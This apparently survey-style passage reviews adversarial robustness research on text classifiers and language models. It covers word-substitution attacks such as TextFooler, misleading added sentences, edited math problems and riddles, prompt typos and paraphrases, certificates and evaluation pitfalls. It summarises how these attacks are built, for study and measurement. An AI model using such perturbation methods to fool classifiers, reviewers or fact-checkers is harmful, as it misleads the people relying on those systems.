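Researchers still use TextFooler, including on large language models. These models may not output a probability for each label, so *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adapts the attack to use the confidence that a model states in words. The adapted attack removes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the stated confidence changes.

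*Decomposed Trust* (2025) tests language models on texts altered by TextFooler and two similar attacks, and measures robustness by how much accuracy drops compared with the original texts. It scores the answers to both versions of each text against the original label, as the usual tests on images do.

The choice of attack also strongly affects the result. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), TextFooler succeeded on 66.7% of inputs to one BERT classifier, while another word-substitution attack, A2T, succeeded on 25.4%. The success rate of a single attack is therefore of little use in judging a classifier unless we know which substitutions the attack permits and how well it searches.

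Some recent attacks substitute words with the wrong meaning. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) studies language models that review scientific papers, and one of its sample attacks replaces "implicit" with "explicit". *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a human check of altered texts from a fact-checking task, in which only 7% kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. A small edit is much more likely to change the correct label in fact-checking than in sentiment classification, because a different name or date can make a true claim false. Nearly all of the checked texts also targeted a classifier trained to resist such attacks, which may have required more drastic changes.

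Language models may be better than people at rewriting a text without changing its meaning. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), 349 readers judged how well rewritten statements matched a summary of the original. The researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites for straying too far from the original, but did not discard any of the models' rewrites. This fits Mozes and colleagues' finding that people often changed the sentiment of a text while trying to fool a classifier.

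Because human judges are expensive, some researchers now use language models to check altered texts. *LBA* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4o. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared a model's judgments with two people's on whether two texts meant the same thing. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.680 between the model and one person, 0.639 between the model and the other, and 0.634 between the two people.

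That is encouraging, but average agreement can hide the examples the check is meant to find, which are those where people reject the intended label. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), which studies tests of grammar, warns that a model may agree with the intended label more often than people do and so miss these examples.

### Certificates for text

One kind of certificate for text starts with a list of permitted substitutes for each word and proves that no combination of them changes the decision. Checking every combination is impractical, because a 20-word review with four substitutes per word has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, versions. *CluCERT* (2025) computes certificates against word substitution for language models, using substitutes from WordNet, neighbouring word vectors and specialist word lists.

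Another kind of certificate covers every change up to a given edit distance and needs no list of synonyms. *AdaptDel* (2025) obtains one by randomized smoothing, deleting random words from copies of the text instead of adding noise.

Suppose each word has a probability d of being deleted, and the winning label has probability p. If an attacker replaces r words, the chance that the deletions remove all r of them is dʳ. In those cases, the same deletions leave the same text as before the attack. The attack can therefore affect at most a share 1 − dʳ of the copies, and the label's new probability is at least

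p − 1 + dʳ

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives this bound. With p = 0.95 and d = 0.9, the label's probability is at least 0.54 after five replacements and at least 0.48 after six. With only two labels, five replacements therefore cannot change the decision.

That guarantee includes replacing "superb" with "dreadful". In a short review, five such replacements can easily reverse the true label, and the certificate then proves that the classifier mislabels the new review. The guarantee makes more sense for a long text in which no five words determine the label. A high deletion rate also removes most of the evidence. At d = 0.9, a 20-word review keeps only two words on average.

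A certificate based on a synonym list seems to avoid this, but only if the list contains real synonyms. If the list pairs "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic" with "sappy", the classifier must still label a positive review as positive after those substitutions to be certified. Lists of neighbouring word vectors can contain many such pairs, as Chiang and Lee's counts suggest. The certificate also doesn't cover synonyms missing from the list, or any rewording that adds, removes or reorders words.

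People could check the list once, which would take much less work than checking every altered text. But "urge" can replace "recommend" in some sentences and not in others, so a list that ignores context will either include some bad substitutions or leave out some good ones.

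## One-word edits that ought to change the answer

Synonym substitution is meant to preserve a review's sentiment, but adding "not" usually reverses it. The table gives the edit distance, in words, from one review to a negated version and to a paraphrase.

| Review | Words edited | True label |
|---|---|---|
| I would watch this film again | 0 | positive |
| I would not watch this film again | 1 | negative |
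| Happy to see it a second time | 7 | positive |

The negated review is nearer to the original than the paraphrase is, but it has a different label. Any budget that covers the paraphrase therefore also covers the negated review, as does even the smallest budget, one word. A classifier that gives the same answer for every text within such a budget has an invariance failure, like the models that Tramèr and colleagues tested on edited digits.

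### Sentences that almost answer the question

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, used the term overstability for this weakness, in which a model can't tell a sentence that answers a question from one that merely shares words with it. They tested for it on SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a phrase from its paragraph.

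Their attack added one misleading sentence to the end of the paragraph. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", a program replaced "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign", then turned the result into a statement with an invented answer: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers corrected the grammar, and others removed any sentence that contradicted the right answer. The attack then tried the remaining sentences on the model and kept the most damaging one.

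The researchers scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one. The average across 16 published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. When the added sentence was chosen at random from the approved ones, the systems averaged 46.6. People scored 89.2 in that case, not far below their 92.6 on the original paragraphs.

The model's answer changes in this experiment although the correct answer stays the same, so for the paragraph as a whole these are sensitivity failures. The model is overstable in how it handles the added sentence. After "ABC" is changed to "NBC", that sentence no longer answers the question, but the model still takes its answer from it.

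### Texts edited until the correct answer changes

Later researchers collected edits that change the correct answer. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to revise about 2,400 film reviews. The workers had to make the opposite label apply, keep the review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One revision changed "worst" to "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. The edits were often larger than one word, and some replaced several phrases.

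The workers also edited pairs of sentences for an inference task, in which a classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They changed one sentence in each pair so that a different label applied, and left the other alone. The table gives classifiers' accuracy after training on about 1,700 original texts, and after training on those texts plus edited ones.

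| Task and classifier | Original texts | Edited texts | Edited texts, after training on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, linear classifier | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.3% |
| Sentiment, BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% | 95.1% |
| Inference with the first sentence edited, BERT | 72.2% | 39.7% | 64.6% |

The linear classifier did no better than guessing on the edited reviews. It relied partly on words such as "horror" and "romantic", which appear more often with one sentiment than the other but which the workers had no reason to change. Training on both versions of each review removes that correlation.

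A linear classifier trained only on edited reviews got 91.2% of edited reviews right but only 58.3% of the originals, so the edited reviews weren't simply harder. The edits may have had a distinctive style, though, since BERT distinguished edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time.

With only two labels, a classifier that gets an edited review wrong has given the old label, whether it ignored the edit or misinterpreted it. The inference task has three labels, which makes these explanations easier to separate. Kaushik and colleagues trained a network on only the second sentence of each pair. It was right on 69.0% of the original pairs but only 15.4% of those in which workers had edited the first sentence. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%. A merely weak model should do about as well as guessing, but this network did much worse because its input left out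 the edited sentence and it tended to repeat the old answer.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to examples from ten datasets. In most cases the experts were the researchers who had built the dataset, and their edits usually changed the correct answer. They didn't consult a model while editing, so that the edits would not target one model's peculiarities. A contrast set is a group of edited versions of one original. The formal definition requires every edited version to lie within a distance ε of the original, but in practice the experts judged what was close. Consistency is the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right.

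| Task | Score on originals | Score on edited versions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Questions that need arithmetic or sorting | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

In the last task, a program has to work out that in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks". If the phrase becomes "with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". If the program's errors on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right in about 30% of pairs (0.647 × 0.46). The actual figure was 17.3%, which suggests that it often gave the same answer to both versions even though the correct answers differ.

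Gardner and colleagues also tested members of their own group who hadn't made the edits, on four of the datasets. These people's scores fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points. Their largest drop was on questions about what a phrase refers to. The model's score fell by 15.1 points on those questions, and part of that drop may be because the edits made them harder.

These scores are out of date, because much stronger language models have replaced the systems that produced them. The tests are still a useful complement to synonym substitution, as Wang, Wang and Yang argue in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021). Contrast sets can reveal when a model keeps its answer after an edit that should change it, which synonym substitution misses. But a classifier that reversed its answer after every edit would do well on two-label contrast sets, so a test with synonyms is needed to expose the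 fault.

### Competition problems whose old method stops working

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, used both kinds of edit to test mathematical reasoning. They started with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each, changing as little text as possible. The original method still works after the simple edit but fails after the hard one. Both edits change the correct answer, so a model can't succeed by repeating a memorised one.

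In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random to give presentations, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. Each consecutive group allows only two orders, because the person in the middle seat has to present second, so 20 of the 720 ordered choices qualify and the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the new condition to "all three sit consecutively" and answered 1/12. Over 20 attempts it got the problem right half the time, and 30% of its errors were of this kind.

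The researchers tested 18 models, without letting them run code.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

A model that noticed every edit could still lose many points, because the students deliberately wrote hard edits that need more advanced mathematics. The last column is therefore not a reliable measure of excess invariance.

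The wrong answers are a better measure of how often models missed the edit. For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of the errors on hard edits repeated the original problem's answer. GPT-4o got 169 of these problems wrong, so at most 16 of its errors were invariance failures in the strict sense. The three exceptions were o1-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash. All three were among the four best models on the hard edits, so they made fewer errors of other kinds.

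This count misses cases where a model applies the old method and gets a new wrong answer. Huang and colleagues therefore read through 20 error cases from problems where the model had solved the original or the simple version. They attributed 40% of these errors for o1-mini and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to memorised methods or assumptions. These estimates are rough because the sample is small, but they suggest that most of the errors had other causes, such as faulty algebra or missing knowledge.

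When shown the original problem and its solution, large models corrected 24–40% of their errors on the hard edits but began to fail problems they had previously solved. Most models gained less than five points overall.

### Edits that make the problem easier

A better test of excess invariance uses edits that remove what makes a problem hard. If a model solves a hard puzzle but fails an easier one that looks almost the same, lack of ability is a poor explanation for the failure.

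*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 158 pairs of short problems in Chinese, mostly at elementary-school level. In one original problem, two cars 300 km apart drive towards each other, and the question is when they will meet. In the edited version they drive away from each other, so they never meet. OpenAI's o1 scored 86.1% on the originals and 29.9% on the edited problems, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.5% to 22.7%.

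The models might have treated the edits as misprints, as a person who saw the edited question in a textbook reasonably could. To check this, the researchers told the models that the problems contained no mistakes and to take the wording literally. This raised o1's score to 41.0% and DeepSeek-R1's to 26.3%, so assumed misprints explain only a small part of the drop.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) added a control for ability in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. One of their 97 puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both take the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting changes the difference between any two colours' numbers by 0 or 3, so two colours can both disappear only if their numbers start a multiple of 3 apart. No two colours do, so the answer is no. Changing the 13 to 15 makes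 the answer yes, because the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and turn maroon.

For 64 of the edited puzzles, the researchers also wrote a version with the same logic in an unfamiliar setting. The chameleons became football fans, with 31 supporting one team, 31 another and 49 a third. Every model did better on these versions than on the edited puzzles. Since the reasoning is the same in both, at least some of the failures must come from the edited puzzles' resemblance to the originals.

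### Whether newer models still miss the edit

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found the same kind of failure in all eleven models it tested, with only narrow improvements in the newer ones. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers changed a few words in 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday comes three days after Friday.

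| | Original riddles | Edited riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average accuracy | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people, average accuracy | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People found the edited versions much easier, so greater difficulty can't explain the models' drop. In 90.8% of their errors on edited riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick when a literal answer was enough.

The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the edited version. General ability should help with both, so this is strong evidence that remembering the original interferes with answering the edited version.

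The gap therefore remained for most of these models, although it was much smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually switched to a literal answer when the trick was gone. None of the nine models used an extended reasoning mode, which might have helped them notice the edit. Extended reasoning made little difference in Yan and colleagues' 2025 tests, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25.1% on edited problems with it and 26.8% without it, but that may not hold for newer models.

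Two other studies suggest that familiarity still matters. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), several models answered "switch" to an altered probability puzzle, although that answer is right only for the classic version. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) tested twelve models on computer science problems, first in their textbook wording and then with that wording disguised. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 56.4% on problems that computers can solve efficiently, and from 61.4% to 41.9% on NP-complete ones. The rewriting was designed to make the models fail, so some drop was expected, but the larger drop on the easier class suggests that familiar wording had inflated the original scores.

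None of these 2026 studies reused MATH-Perturb's problems, so they don't show how far the gap between scores on its simple and hard edits has narrowed. A higher score on the hard edits wouldn't show whether models have become less invariant, because better mathematical ability alone would raise it. The edited riddles and puzzles are more informative because they are easy to solve once a model notices the change.

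## Language models and prompts reworded without a change of meaning

Changing one word of a riddle can change its correct answer, but typos, extra spaces and rewording usually shouldn't affect the answer to a prompt. They may still change a language model's answer, and several groups of researchers have measured how often this happens. Most measured the average effect of ordinary edits rather than the smallest edit that changes the answer to a particular prompt.

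### What counts as a different answer

A minimal perturbation must change the model's decision. This is easy to check when the model returns one label from a list. But a language model can give the same answer as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital is Paris", so a tester needs a rule for which differences count as a change of decision.

The simplest rule for deciding whether a model's answer has changed is to compare something checkable in the text, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option or the final number in a calculation. According to *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), most studies have concentrated on prompt formats or used multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank tasks. When answers are freer, the measured effect of rewording depends on the rule. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, replaced words with synonyms in 1,000 questions about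 Wikipedia passages. GPT-4.1 Nano then gave the exact reference answer 5.3 percentage points less often, but its score for similarity of meaning fell by only 2.1 points, so some of the answers newly counted as wrong were probably the old answers in other words.

Creative tasks have no reference answer. *AlienBench* (2026), which asks models to imagine a creature, collects ten responses to each of five rewordings of its prompt. It compares the models' average scores and ranking across the wordings.

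Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, compares probabilities instead of finished answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Maloyan takes the model's answer to the original prompt x and computes the probabilities at each step of that answer, first after x and then after an edited prompt x′. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of probabilities is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no possible token in common. Its average over all the steps is D(x, x′), and the robustness at x is

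R(x) = 1 − max D(x, x′) over all x′ within distance ε of x

The model's robustness is the average of R(x) over prompts. This measure doesn't need a decision boundary, but it gives every token the same weight. If an edit changes one token of a 100-token answer from "safe" to "unsafe" and has no other effect, D is at most 0.01. An edit that makes the model open with "It's" instead of "Paris" can produce a larger D without changing the answer. For systems that return a verdict, Maloyan therefore uses a second measure, the share of inputs whose verdict stays the same under every edit within the budget.

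### Separating the effect of an edit from chance

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 80% of the time with either of two wordings. If a tester runs each wording once, the answers to about 16% of the questions (0.8 × 0.2) will go from right to wrong, even though the rewording has no effect.

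The temperature setting controls this randomness, and at 0 the model always chooses the most probable token. But *ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports that answers still varied between runs, possibly because of how providers process requests in batches. Giving models more computation for reasoning didn't reduce the variation. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase and Gonnermann-Müller, 2026) attributes 10–34% of the variance in output to differences between runs of the same model.

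A tester can account for chance variation in a model's answers by running every prompt several times. *Compared to What?* (2026) used ten answers per prompt to study edits to 100 medical cases. For each case, the tester can pool the ten answers from before the edit with the ten from after it and shuffle them into two new groups thousands of times. If the shuffled groups rarely differ as much as the real ones, chance is a poor explanation for the difference. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar test that also estimates the size of the effect.

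*Compared to What?* compares the effects of edits with those of both repeated runs and ordinary paraphrases of the same case. Some edits had effects well beyond chance, but no larger than those of a paraphrase. A researcher who used only repeated runs would have wrongly attributed these effects to the detail that the edit changed.

### Three distances that disagree

Maloyan describes three distances between prompts. The Hamming distance counts the positions at which two prompts of equal length have different tokens, and its typical budget is 1 to 5. The edit distance, counted here in tokens, has a typical budget of 1 to 10. The embedding distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the prompts' vectors, and its typical budget is 0.05 to 0.2.

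Suppose the original prompt is "please list the drugs safe in pregnancy", and each word is one token. The last column gives made-up but plausible values for an embedding model that captures meaning well.

| Edited prompt | Hamming | Edit | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| please list the drugs unsafe in pregnancy | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| please name the medicines harmless in pregnancy | 3 | 3 | 0.08 |
| list the drugs safe in pregnancy please | 7 | 2 | 0.02 |

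Moving "please" to the end shifts every other word by one place, so all seven positions differ, but the move takes only one deletion and one insertion. Each distance ranks the three edits in a different order. A limit of one edit allows only the prompt with "unsafe", which reverses the request, while a limit of 0.1 on embedding distance allows only the other two prompts.

Real embedding models may do worse than this. Chiang and Lee found that sentence vectors barely distinguished synonyms from antonyms, and Maloyan warns that the distance depends on the embedding model.

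### Typos, padding and paraphrases

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, March 2026) is the broadest recent test of such edits. It alters the questions in eight existing benchmarks in four ways. Word-level edits include typos, extra spaces, and split or merged words. Padding adds five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Added context includes personas and emotional phrases. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases by changing the vocabulary, changing the sentence structure, or rewriting the question freely.

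The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for five of the eight models. Each figure is an average over six multiple-choice benchmarks for the most harmful kind of edit in its category.

| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
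| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The word-level edits weren't always small. By default, each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo, so a 40-word question would have about 20 altered words, well over the edit budgets that Maloyan lists.

Paraphrases did little harm to any of these models except GPT-5, which lost 5.7 points. Romanou and colleagues offer two explanations for the small effect. Models may really be more robust to new wording than to surface noise, or a paraphrase by another language model may make the question easier, by standardising its language or using phrasing that suits models. Tokenisation probably matters too, because a typo can split a familiar word into rare tokens, while a paraphrase consists of ordinary words. These explanations don't account for GPT-5's loss.

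Applying a single kind of edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks changed the ranking most. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step raised its accuracy but hardly made it more robust. Its average loss under three word-level edits fell from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variance of each model's results, scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, into two parts:

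total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The second part comes from questions that the model gets right in some versions and wrong in others. Its share of the total variance, called the brittleness score, was about half for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. A model can have a high score even if rewording rarely changes whether its answers are correct. For example, a model that answers 100 questions in ten versions each and makes one mistake in the 1,000 answers has a brittleness score of 90%, because almost all of its tiny variance lies within one question. The researchers acknowledge that the score also includes any random variation between runs, because they ran each prompt only once.

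### Synonyms, sentence structure and number formats

Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models separately on changes to vocabulary and changes to sentence structure. A version of Llama 3.3 70B generated both kinds of rewording, using a grammar parser's output to restructure sentences, for example from active to passive. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 points and restructuring by 1.64. On questions about Wikipedia passages, scored with partial credit, the drops were much closer, at 3.38 points for synonyms and 2.72 for restructuring. Model rankings hardly changed on MMLU but were less stable on the Wikipedia questions and on a set of open-ended clinical questions.

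The MMLU result seems to conflict with *Brittlebench*. Llama 3.3 70B lost 9.3 points to synonyms on MMLU, compared with an average of 0.9 points to the most harmful paraphrases in *Brittlebench*. The benchmarks only partly overlap, but the quality of the rewriting probably explains more of the difference. One MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". The instructions were to preserve technical terms, but changing the correct option removed the name that the question tests, which might make a psychology student hesitate too.

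Larger models tended to lose more accuracy on MMLU, which Kostić and colleagues take as evidence that size doesn't guarantee robustness. But this is partly because the smallest models had little accuracy to lose. One scored 25.7% before the edits, about what guessing among four options would give.

Arithmetic problems can be edited in ways that more clearly preserve their meaning. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) changed either the characters' names or the format of the numbers (for example, from "$5" to "5 dollars") in 677 school-level problems. The table shows how many problems each model solved in the original version but not in the edited one.

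| Model | All edits | Names | Number formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These rates are very high, but the models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The count also leaves out problems that a model solved only after the edit, so it doesn't measure the net loss of accuracy.

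The net loss in accuracy can be just as misleading, because answers that become right offset answers that become wrong. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, describes a library of 68 prompt edits and previews tests on 1,172 science questions. One edit, which swaps easily confused words such as "of" and "off", lowered average accuracy by only 0.85 points, although about 50 answers changed in each model. If 30 answers went from right to wrong and 20 went from wrong to right, the net loss would be 10 answers, or 0.85 points.

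### Whether the meaning stayed the same

All these studies rely on the label-preservation assumption, and researchers increasingly ask another language model to check it.

Tran used Llama 3.3 70B to judge whether the texts in each of 313 pairs had the same meaning, and also measured the edit distance between them. When the edit distance is high, a "same" verdict can't be explained by the texts being nearly identical. The verdict may still be wrong, because large edits can change a text's meaning. The test used only six source texts, and at least one verdict looks wrong. The model judged "What is the capital of France" to mean the same as a question that begins "Why did the capital of France", which is unlikely to be a request for the city's name.

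Romanou and colleagues used a narrower standard, which requires only that the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to find it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest word-level edits and rejected five. Some edits had damaged phrases like "greater than". Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's in 94% of cases.

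That agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. GPT-5 accepted almost every question, so most of the disagreements were presumably questions that the experts rejected. If the experts were right, broken questions could explain part of the 6 to 9 points that models lost to word-level edits. (The experts agreed with each other in only 89% of cases, so some of the mistakes may be theirs.)

A model used as a judge may also share the tested model's weaknesses. If both miss an added "not", the judge will accept the edit as harmless and the tested model will keep its old answer. The test then counts an invariance failure as robustness. Judges' verdicts can also vary between identical requests, even at temperature 0, according to evidence cited in *MARO* (2026).

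*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026), which examines whether models attend first to a living being or to an object, checked its rewordings more strictly. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 prompts, and the researchers kept only the 262 that two other models both accepted. They also read 50 of the rewordings themselves and found no changes of meaning. The four models tested showed no statistically reliable shift in how often they put the living being first. However, as with the swapped words, the average can stay stable even when individual answers change in opposite directions.

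### Average sensitivity and the smallest harmful edit

A model can do well on every type of rewording and still be easy to fool. Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions in five wordings each, and each wording causes errors on a different ten questions. Both the model's average accuracy and its accuracy on the worst wording are then 90%. But it answers only 50 questions correctly in all five wordings, so its robust accuracy over this set is 50%. A search over other wordings might lower it further.

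Most of the studies above report a figure like the 90%. The *Brittlebench* figures use the most harmful kind of edit for each benchmark, but they are still averages over questions. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly built paraphrases to preserve meaning and add variety, without looking for the most damaging ones.

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced up to 5% of the tokens in a text with either random tokens or tokens that a gradient search had chosen to raise the model's loss, using the same positions for both. In GPT-2, the chosen tokens raised the loss about 1.6 times as much as the random ones. In all six models tested, they also changed more of the text the model then generated. But the models were old or small, and neither kind of replacement had to preserve the text's meaning. The search also did not choose which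 positions to change, so it probably missed the worst case.

*Beyond Magic Words* (2025) comes closer to a worst-case search for prompts. It uses a language model to generate slightly altered versions of a prompt that keep its intent, and looks for the ones that perform worst. The search is meant to improve the prompt, though, and it doesn't show that an edit it finds is the smallest one that lowers performance.

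Truly measuring the robustness radius would require a fixed distance measure, a rule for what counts as a changed answer, and a search for the smallest harmful edit to each prompt, like the searches used in synonym attacks on classifiers. The number of possible edits grows quickly with the number of tokens replaced. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 50-token prompt allows about 5 million replacements of one token and about 12 trillion of two.

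The search would also have to allow for chance. If a model answers every wording correctly 99% of the time, trying 500 rewordings once each has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one wrong answer. The tester therefore has to rerun the smallest edit that changed the answer several times before attributing the change to the wording. People should also check that edit, because a search for changed answers will tend to find changes of meaning that a model judge missed. Even then, the edit's size is only an upper bound on the radius, unless a proof or an exhaustive test rules out every smaller edit.

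Occasionally, changing a single character changes a model's answer. In one of Tran's examples, "Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" is edited to begin "Which off the following", and a model's answer changes from "Wind" to "Snow". The test compared the scores that the model gave to the listed answers, so random token sampling didn't cause the change. No edit is smaller than one character, so the model's radius on this question is exactly 1 in character edits. Such cases don't show what the radius is on questions where none of the edits tried changed the answer.

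### Correcting the average shift

In May 2026, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues proposed a low-compute remedy for ordinary edits in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*. They found that random edits often shift a model's internal values in a consistent direction. Suppose a model answers "yes" when a score is above zero, and typos lower that score by 1 on average. Typos would then lower a prompt's score from 0.5 to about −0.5, and adding 1 would restore the answer. But adding 1 to a clean prompt that correctly scores −0.5 would raise its score to 0.5 and produce the wrong answer.

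To limit this damage, the researchers fitted a prompt-dependent correction using pairs of clean and edited prompts, without the correct answers. They tested it on classification tasks where the models did well on clean prompts but edits lowered their accuracy. Format edits change the prompt's template, and text edits include typos, invisible or look-alike characters, and markup.

| Edits | Model | Accuracy lost to the edits | Share of the loss recovered | Change on clean prompts |
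|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Llama 3.1 8B | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| Format | Olmo 3 7B | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
| Format | Qwen 3 8B | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
| Text | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
| Text | Olmo 3 7B | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
| Text | Qwen 3 8B | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

The correction works well for Qwen with format edits. For Llama and Olmo with text edits, it lowers performance on clean prompts about as much as it raises performance on edited ones, so it helps overall only if roughly half or more of the prompts contain such edits.

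Zhou and colleagues also compute certificates, but these cover random edits instead of every edit up to a given size. A certified example keeps its correct answer under at least 90% of the random edits, so an attacker who can choose the wording could still use one of the others that changes the answer. With the correction, the share of examples certified for Qwen under format edits rose from 9.4% to 55.7%.

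Early results on generated text are mixed. Text edits lowered Qwen's score on school-level arithmetic problems by 34.3 points. Correcting the values in layer 8 of the network recovered 68.8% of that loss, but correcting them in layer 32 lowered the score further.

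## Loan records and program files whose values obey rules

A small change to a loan record can produce a record that no lender could receive, because some of its values are determined by others. Prompts don't have this problem, since even a clumsy rewording is still a prompt. The table shows five columns of an invented record and two ways of changing it.

| Column | Original | Lower instalment | Smaller loan |
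|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | $10,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| Term | 36 months | 36 months | 36 months |
| Monthly interest rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Monthly instalment | $332.14 | $331.14 | $298.93 |
| Past defaults | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The term is a category, because this lender offers only 36 or 60 months. The number of past defaults comes from a credit bureau, so the applicant can't edit it. The instalment I follows from the loan amount L, the monthly rate r and the number of months n:

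I = L · r(1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) lists this formula among the rules for real records from Lending Club, an American lending platform.

Lowering the instalment by $1 and leaving the rest alone breaks the formula, so the resulting record is impossible. Asking for a smaller loan is an ordinary change, but it is larger than the impossible one in all four norms. It alters two values instead of one, and its ℓ2 length is about 1,001 instead of 1. Any budget that allows the ordinary change therefore allows the impossible one too.

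### When one dollar should change the decision

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose monthly debt payments exceed 40% of their income. For an applicant who earns $4,000 a month, payments of $1,600 are acceptable and payments of $1,601 are not. The lender's rule determines the true label, so a $1 difference changes it. A model that gives both records the same answer has an invariance failure, which would count as robustness in a test with a budget of $5. A legal minimum age has the same effect on applicants aged 17 and 18. But if the applicant's payments were $900, the decision should stay the same after a change of several hundred dollars, so no single budget suits both cases.

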